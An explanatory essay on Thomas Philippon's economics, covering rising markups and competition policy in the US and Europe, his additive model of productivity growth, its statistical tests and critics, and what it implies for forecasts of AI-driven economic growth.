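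Eeckhout's evidence is also limited, because it comes from listed companies, which account for nearly 40% of GDP and are unusually large. He agrees that more work is needed to be sure. In Gutiérrez and Philippon's own firm-level estimate, which allows for the cost of capital, markups rose by 3.4 percentage points of sales in the United States and 0.9 points in Europe. The two sides therefore disagree about the average firm, but they agree about phones, where Eeckhout attributes Europe's low prices to rules that make network owners open their masts to competitors. The case for European policy is therefore strongest in industries where governments control who may enter, and much less secure for the economy as a whole.

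Gutiérrez and Philippon found no sign that stricter enforcement discouraged innovation on average. European industries with more antitrust cases had, if anything, slightly faster productivity growth afterwards.

### The $5,000 estimate

The book's most quoted estimate is that weak competition costs the median American household about $5,000 a year. Philippon explained the calculation to Schechter by imagining a return to the level of competition in 2000. Lower prices would save the median household about $300 a month, or $3,600 a year, and all households together $500 billion to $600 billion. Cheaper goods would then lead to more sales, hiring and investment, raising private output by about $1 trillion. With output up and profits down by $250 billion, workers' income would rise by $1.25 trillion.

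The median household's real income would rise by about $5,000 in total. By these figures, roughly $1,400 of that must come from the wider expansion and not directly from prices. *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, a newspaper column archived by News Sniffer, attributes the whole $5,000 to higher prices. President Biden's 2021 executive order on competition more accurately attributed it to both higher prices and lower wages.

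*The Great Revealing* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that the claim is wrong and that Philippon defines markets badly. If markups had already risen steeply by 2000, as Eeckhout's data suggest, that year is a poor model of healthy competition, and market power could cost more than Philippon estimates. But if efficient firms caused part of the later increase, restoring the conditions of 2000 would sacrifice some of their gains. The $5,000 figure is best read as a rough estimate of the problem's size if his account of the past 20 years is right.

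### Large technology firms and data

Philippon is sceptical of claims that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft are a new kind of company. In the book he finds that the leading firms of the 2010s made up about 9% of stock-market value, compared with 28% for those of the 1950s. Eeckhout replies that the comparison is misleading because the number of listed companies changed so much in between. The total value of the market also rises when firms everywhere gain market power, which makes the largest firms look smaller by comparison.

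Philippon told Fitch that network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it, cannot by themselves explain the platforms' dominance. He favours either breaking up the platforms or restricting their acquisitions, and he considers data-protection law necessary but insufficient.

Data can be a barrier to entry, since a newcomer may be unable to match the records an established firm has collected. Philippon has co-written two papers on this subject: *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (2019), with Maryam Farboodi, Roxana Mihet and Laura Veldkamp, and *Data Sharing and Market Power with Two-Sided Platforms* (2020), with Rishabh Kirpalani. A two-sided platform connects two groups, such as shoppers and sellers.

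Philippon uses banking as an example of how adding a regulation would make it easier for firms to enter a market. If regulators made banks provide a standard connection through which customers could share their account data, financial technology firms could compete to advise those customers.

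## Additive productivity growth and what it implies for AI

No one can observe total factor productivity (TFP) directly, so economists infer it from output, capital and hours worked. In the usual formula, output is A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is hours, α is capital's share of income (about 0.3) and A is TFP. If capital and hours both rise by 10% and output rises by 12%, TFP has risen by a little under 2%. Economists usually interpret a rise in TFP as better know-how, although errors in measuring output or capital also affect the estimate.

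Since Robert Solow's work in the 1950s, growth theory has mostly assumed that total factor productivity (TFP) compounds like interest. If TFP is A this year, it will be A(1 + g) next year, where g is a constant percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that next year's TFP will instead be A + b, where b is a constant amount.

### A constant increment

In his figures for the United States, TFP starts at 1 in 1947 and rises by 0.0245 a year, reaching about 2.76 after 72 years, in 2019. Its growth rate falls from 2.45% to about 0.9% because the same yearly increase is a smaller share of a larger total. If TFP had kept growing by 2.45% a year, it would have reached 5.7. Philippon thinks economists who have long tried to explain the slowdown in American productivity growth were using the wrong benchmark by comparing it with a constant percentage rate.

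Living standards can still rise by a larger amount each year. Better know-how makes machines more worthwhile, so firms buy more of them, and workers benefit from both. In the standard model, labour productivity (output per hour) is eventually proportional to TFP raised to the power 1/(1 − α), which is about 1.43. As TFP goes from 1 to 2 to 3, output per hour goes from 1 to 2.7 to 4.8, so the second step adds more than the first. Philippon puts the yearly gain around 2010 at about $1,560 per full-time worker. The gains keep growing, but percentage growth drifts towards zero and real interest rates fall.

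The additive benchmark also changes which countries seem to have a productivity problem. Measured in units of American TFP in 1947, the average US increment rose from 0.023 before 1991 to 0.027 afterwards. In the euro area it fell from 0.037 to 0.016, a larger fall than Philippon would expect from the end of post-war catch-up. Denmark and Sweden kept pace with the United States. These figures fit poorly with the contrast between America and Europe in *The Great Reversal*, though competition is only one influence on productivity.

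### Testing the two rules

Both rules can fit past data well, so Philippon compares their forecasts. He imagines two people in 1983 who know American TFP since 1947 and must predict it up to 2019. One assumes that TFP grows by a constant percentage each year, and the other that it grows by a constant amount. If TFP rose by exactly 0.0245 a year, the first would estimate growth of about 1.8% and predict a TFP of 3.5 in 2019, while the second would predict 2.76. Actual TFP stayed much closer to the additive forecast.

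He then repeated the exercise with forecasts from many different years, updating both trends as new data came in. For the United States from 1890 to 2019, the exponential rule's long-range errors were 25% to 40% larger than the additive rule's. The additive rule also did better in each of the 23 countries he studied.

The additive rule could outperform the exponential one by chance, because productivity fluctuates from year to year. To check this, Philippon (2023) simulated 5,000 post-war histories with exponential growth in a later version of *Additive Growth*. The additive rule outperformed the exponential one by as much as it does in the real data in about 2% of these histories, or 4% of those in which growth happened to slow down.

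Philippon wrote *Is Growth Additive?* (2026) with Callum Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, and David López-Salido, who works at the Banco de España. The paper uses a more formal test. For each year, both models assign probabilities to the possible levels of TFP ten years later. A model scores well if it gave a high probability to what happened, and the scores are added up over time.

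They start with a weight of 0.1 on the additive model and 0.9 on the exponential one. They also make the weights respond slowly, because the textbook formula can turn a small lead into near certainty. A 3-point lead on their logarithmic score would raise the additive model's weight from 0.1 to 0.69 under the textbook formula, but only to 0.19 under theirs.

The weight on the additive model stayed near 0.1 until about the 1970s, partly because productivity sped up in the 1930s, which made growth look exponential. It then rose close to 1 and stayed there, except for a dip in the 2000s. The ten-year forecasts had a root mean square error (a measure of typical error size) of 0.26 for the additive model and 0.40 for the exponential one, on a scale where TFP was 1 in 1890 and about 8 by 2019. The additive model is clearly the better of the two, but Jones and colleagues accept that they could not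 reject a third model in which increments grow slowly.

They also find that professional forecasters' ten-year predictions look additive. This is weaker evidence, because additive and compound growth barely differ over ten years when growth is slow. For example, growth of 1% a year adds up to 10.5% if it compounds and 10% if it doesn't.

The results are less uniform outside the United States. The additive model made better forecasts in 22 of 23 countries. Jones and colleagues name Ireland as the exception in their text, but in their table of forecast errors it is Greece. Taiwan's TFP rose in a nearly straight line through its boom. The evidence for China is ambiguous because its growth took off around 1980 and sped up again after 2000.

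Their February draft claimed strong evidence for additive growth "across countries and time periods". The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued a new version of *Is Growth Additive?*, listed for July in RePEc's *nep-gro New Economics Papers* (2026). In its abstract, they claim strong evidence only for the United States and describe other countries' data as consistent with the additive model. They also now call growth "conditionally additive", which fits a model whose increment can change.

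In *Additive Growth*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that TFP may be a leftover with little meaning, and that it may look low simply because more innovation now arrives inside new equipment. The choice of measure matters, because American TFP increments shrink somewhat in recent decades if economists count better schooling as an input instead of as part of TFP. Philippon includes schooling in TFP, and warns that growth could be slower if the educational gains of the twentieth century cannot be repeated.

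Cowen also notes that GDP appears to grow exponentially. Philippon replies that income per person should curve upwards whether productivity growth is additive or exponential, and that a quadratic curve fits American income since 1890 slightly better than an exponential one.

### Do ideas build on each other?

David Weil, an economist at Brown University, doubts that the gains from inventions merely add up. He told the *New York Times* for a 2022 column, archived by News Sniffer, that someone who invents something next year will work in a better lab because of this year's inventions.

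Philippon agrees that inventions can help later ones but thinks the effect usually stops after a step or two. A microscope helps researchers find new molecules, and the molecules improve health. For growth to be exponential, the molecules would also have to help people build better microscopes, and so on without end.

Philippon illustrates the difference by imagining that the productivity surge of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. Under exponential growth, American TFP today would be 58% higher and output per hour about twice as high. Under additive growth, TFP would be 10% higher and GDP about 15% higher. He finds the exponential result implausible, and it does seem large for a 20-year head start.

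He also has direct evidence from the January 2023 version of *Additive Growth*, where he estimated how strongly the size of TFP increments depends on the level of TFP. On a scale where 0 means additive growth and 1 means exponential growth, the estimate was 0.01, with a standard error of 0.16. This is hard to reconcile with full compounding but does not rule out a modest version of Weil's better-lab effect. The estimate also relies on overlapping ten-year changes that cover only about seven separate decades.

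Weil also argues that progress depends on how much research people do. Research effort has grown a great deal since the war. If increments have stayed the same size, each researcher must be adding less than before. Philippon acknowledges that his model does not explain why.

### The jumps of 1650, 1830 and 1930

A constant increment cannot describe all of history, because a straight line through post-war American TFP would reach zero around 1906 if extended backwards. Philippon therefore allows the increment to jump when a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads through the economy and prompts further inventions. He finds three jumps since 1600, using British data for the first two and American data for the last.

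| Approximate date | TFP at the jump (1890 = 1) | New yearly increment | Increment as % of TFP | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 0.4 | 0.0014 | 0.35% | Farming and cottage industry |
| 1830 | 0.7 | 0.0058 | 0.82% | Steam power and iron |
| 1930 | 1.75 | 0.057 | 3.26% | Electricity and the combustion engine |

In Philippon's 2022 rule, a new general-purpose technology has a roughly 0.5% to 1% chance of arriving in any given year. Growth is additive between arrivals because TFP keeps rising by the same increment. Each arrival resets that increment to some percentage of the TFP level reached by then, so later increments build on earlier growth.

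The evidence for 1650 is much weaker than for 1930. Philippon has no direct measure of British TFP that far back, so he infers it from income per person and assumes working hours were stable. But hours probably rose, since rural families seem to have worked more as cottage industry spread.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, finds the post-war evidence compelling but the account of the jumps incomplete. He points out in *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, published by The Roots of Progress, that growth over very long periods has been faster than exponential. Jumps should therefore become larger and more frequent, but Philippon gives them a fixed probability and offers no theory of their size. Crawford also asks why computers did not produce a jump.

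Because each new increment is a percentage of current TFP, later jumps are larger in absolute terms even if the percentage stays the same. The percentages have also risen, although nothing in the model explains why. The gap between jumps shrank from about 180 years to 100, but the present era has already lasted more than 90 years, and three events are too few to establish a pattern. Philippon speculates that the effect of electricity was fading by the late 1970s and that information technology restored the increment instead of raising it.

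Allowing jumps could also make a straight line appear to fit when it does not. Jones and colleagues tested for this by allowing jumps in both models, and in one version the exponential model had two jumps and the additive model only one. The additive model still performed better. These tests do not help predict the next jump, which is what matters most for AI.

### AI as a fifth gear

Philippon's known remarks on AI and growth date from 2022, before ChatGPT. In the paper, he wrote that exponential growth in services seemed all but impossible "short of a true AI revolution". In the *New York Times* interview, he compared the historical jumps to gear changes, counting the large one around 1930 as two, and said the open question was whether AI would be "the fifth gear". He also accepted that robots that build better robots, and so on, would produce exponential growth, but he considered this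 a rare exception and offered lawyers as a counterexample.

The February 2026 draft does not mention AI. Philippon does not appear to have commented publicly on AI and growth since then, and economists in that debate do not appear to cite his model. The arithmetic below is therefore based on his equations but is not his forecast.

If AI caused a jump as large as that of the 1930s, TFP would rise each year by 3.26% of today's level, compared with about 0.83% if the post-war linear trend continues.

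| Years after the jump | TFP with the jump | TFP growth that year | TFP without the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.3% | 100 |
| 10 | 133 | 2.5% | 108 |
| 20 | 165 | 2.0% | 117 |
| 30 | 198 | 1.6% | 125 |

After 30 years, TFP would be 58% higher than without the jump. That would raise living standards enormously, but it is far from explosive growth. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a single year. With population constant and capital keeping pace, output growth of 30% would need TFP growth of about 20%, or six times the 1930s jump, and the growth rate would start falling immediately.

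A larger jump is possible. The percentage roughly quadrupled between 1830 and 1930, and if it quadrupled again, TFP growth would start at 13%. Three jumps are a poor basis for either this extrapolation or the assumption that the 1930s set a ceiling.

### Why additive growth could still explode

The discussion so far treats AI as one more technology that human researchers exploit. *Could AI accelerate economic growth?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI could instead multiply the amount of research being done. Around 20 million people now work in research and development, perhaps a thousand times the research effort of two thousand years ago, and the essay attributes faster growth to that increase rather than to any single invention.

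In Philippon's 2022 paper, the yearly increment to productivity depends on research effort. When people do the research, the number of researchers limits that effort. If AI does it, a richer economy can buy more computers and do more research, which makes the economy richer still.

Suppose the increment to TFP is proportional to research effort, and AI research grows in line with output. When TFP doubles, output rises 2.7 times, as in the earlier example, so the increment also rises 2.7 times. Because TFP has only doubled, its percentage growth rate is about a third higher. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last, even though each idea only adds to the stock of knowledge.

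Much depends on the returns to extra research. If the increment rose only with the square root of research effort, it would grow by a factor of 1.6 while TFP doubled, so the growth rate would fall.

Erdil and Besiroglu give λ/φ + β > 1 as a general condition for accelerating growth. λ measures how strongly research spending raises productivity growth, φ how quickly ideas get harder to find, and β how much output depends on inputs that investment can multiply. In their equation, additive growth is the case where φ = 1, so the condition becomes λ + β > 1. If investment can multiply only ordinary capital, β is about 0.3 and λ must exceed 0.7. If AI can replace workers throughout the economy, β approaches 1 and even a small λ is enough.

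Rapid growth might not require TFP to rise. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy where TFP stays constant but investment can buy digital workers as well as machines. They estimate that running an AI equal to a human worker could cost about $15,000 a year, assuming software as efficient as the brain. At that cost, output would grow by more than 30% a year if the economy saved at least a fifth of its income. Philippon's finding does not apply to this scenario because it concerns TFP, not the number of workers.

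The additive model is therefore evidence against expecting explosive growth from past trends, but it is weak evidence about an economy in which AI replaces researchers and workers. The larger obstacle to explosive growth may be work that AI cannot do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones of Stanford notes that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet their users are not 100 million times more productive. The slowest essential tasks, which he calls weak links, hold back the rest.

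*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports illustrative figures from Jones, which suggest that automating all cognitive labour would raise GDP by only 19%. Spread over 20 years, this gain would add less than one percentage point a year to growth.

### Forecasts and the evidence in 2026

Estimates of AI's effect vary widely. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief expect AI to add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points to annual TFP growth over the next decade. In Philippon's terms, this would make the American increment between a third larger and slightly more than twice as large, well short of a jump like that of the 1930s. Haskel and Corrado estimate that AI could add up to one percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth. Among the older forecasts in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), Goldman Sachs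 expected 1.5 extra percentage points of annual growth, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected 2.8.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to 10% to 15% a year, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. Jones and Tonetti also model automation that speeds up research, but they include weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports their results as output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable sometime after 2100. Different assumptions about bottlenecks explain most of this gap, and Philippon's tests cannot show which assumptions are right.

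Productivity statistics do not yet show a jump caused by generative AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on total US productivity growth has been small so far, and that the causes of the recent pickup probably predate generative AI. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, is more optimistic and thinks the 2025 figures mark the start of a "harvest phase" after years of investment. But his colleague Daniel Rock attributes any AI effect in those figures to the machine learning of the 2010s, so the two sides may disagree less about generative AI than that headline suggests.

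Carollo and colleagues see signs that AI is already speeding up research, including in mathematics, protein science and AI itself. These signs matter more for the additive model than the current growth rate does, because research effort would increase before productivity increments did.

The absence of a jump in 2026 is only weak evidence that none is coming. Philippon estimates that statisticians in 1830 would not have recognised that era's jump until about 1850, and that electricity raised the American increment decades after its discovery. A sudden jump on the scale of the 1930s would be easier to spot and should show up within a few years, because it would add about 2.4 percentage points to TFP growth, twice the usual year-to-year variation since the war.
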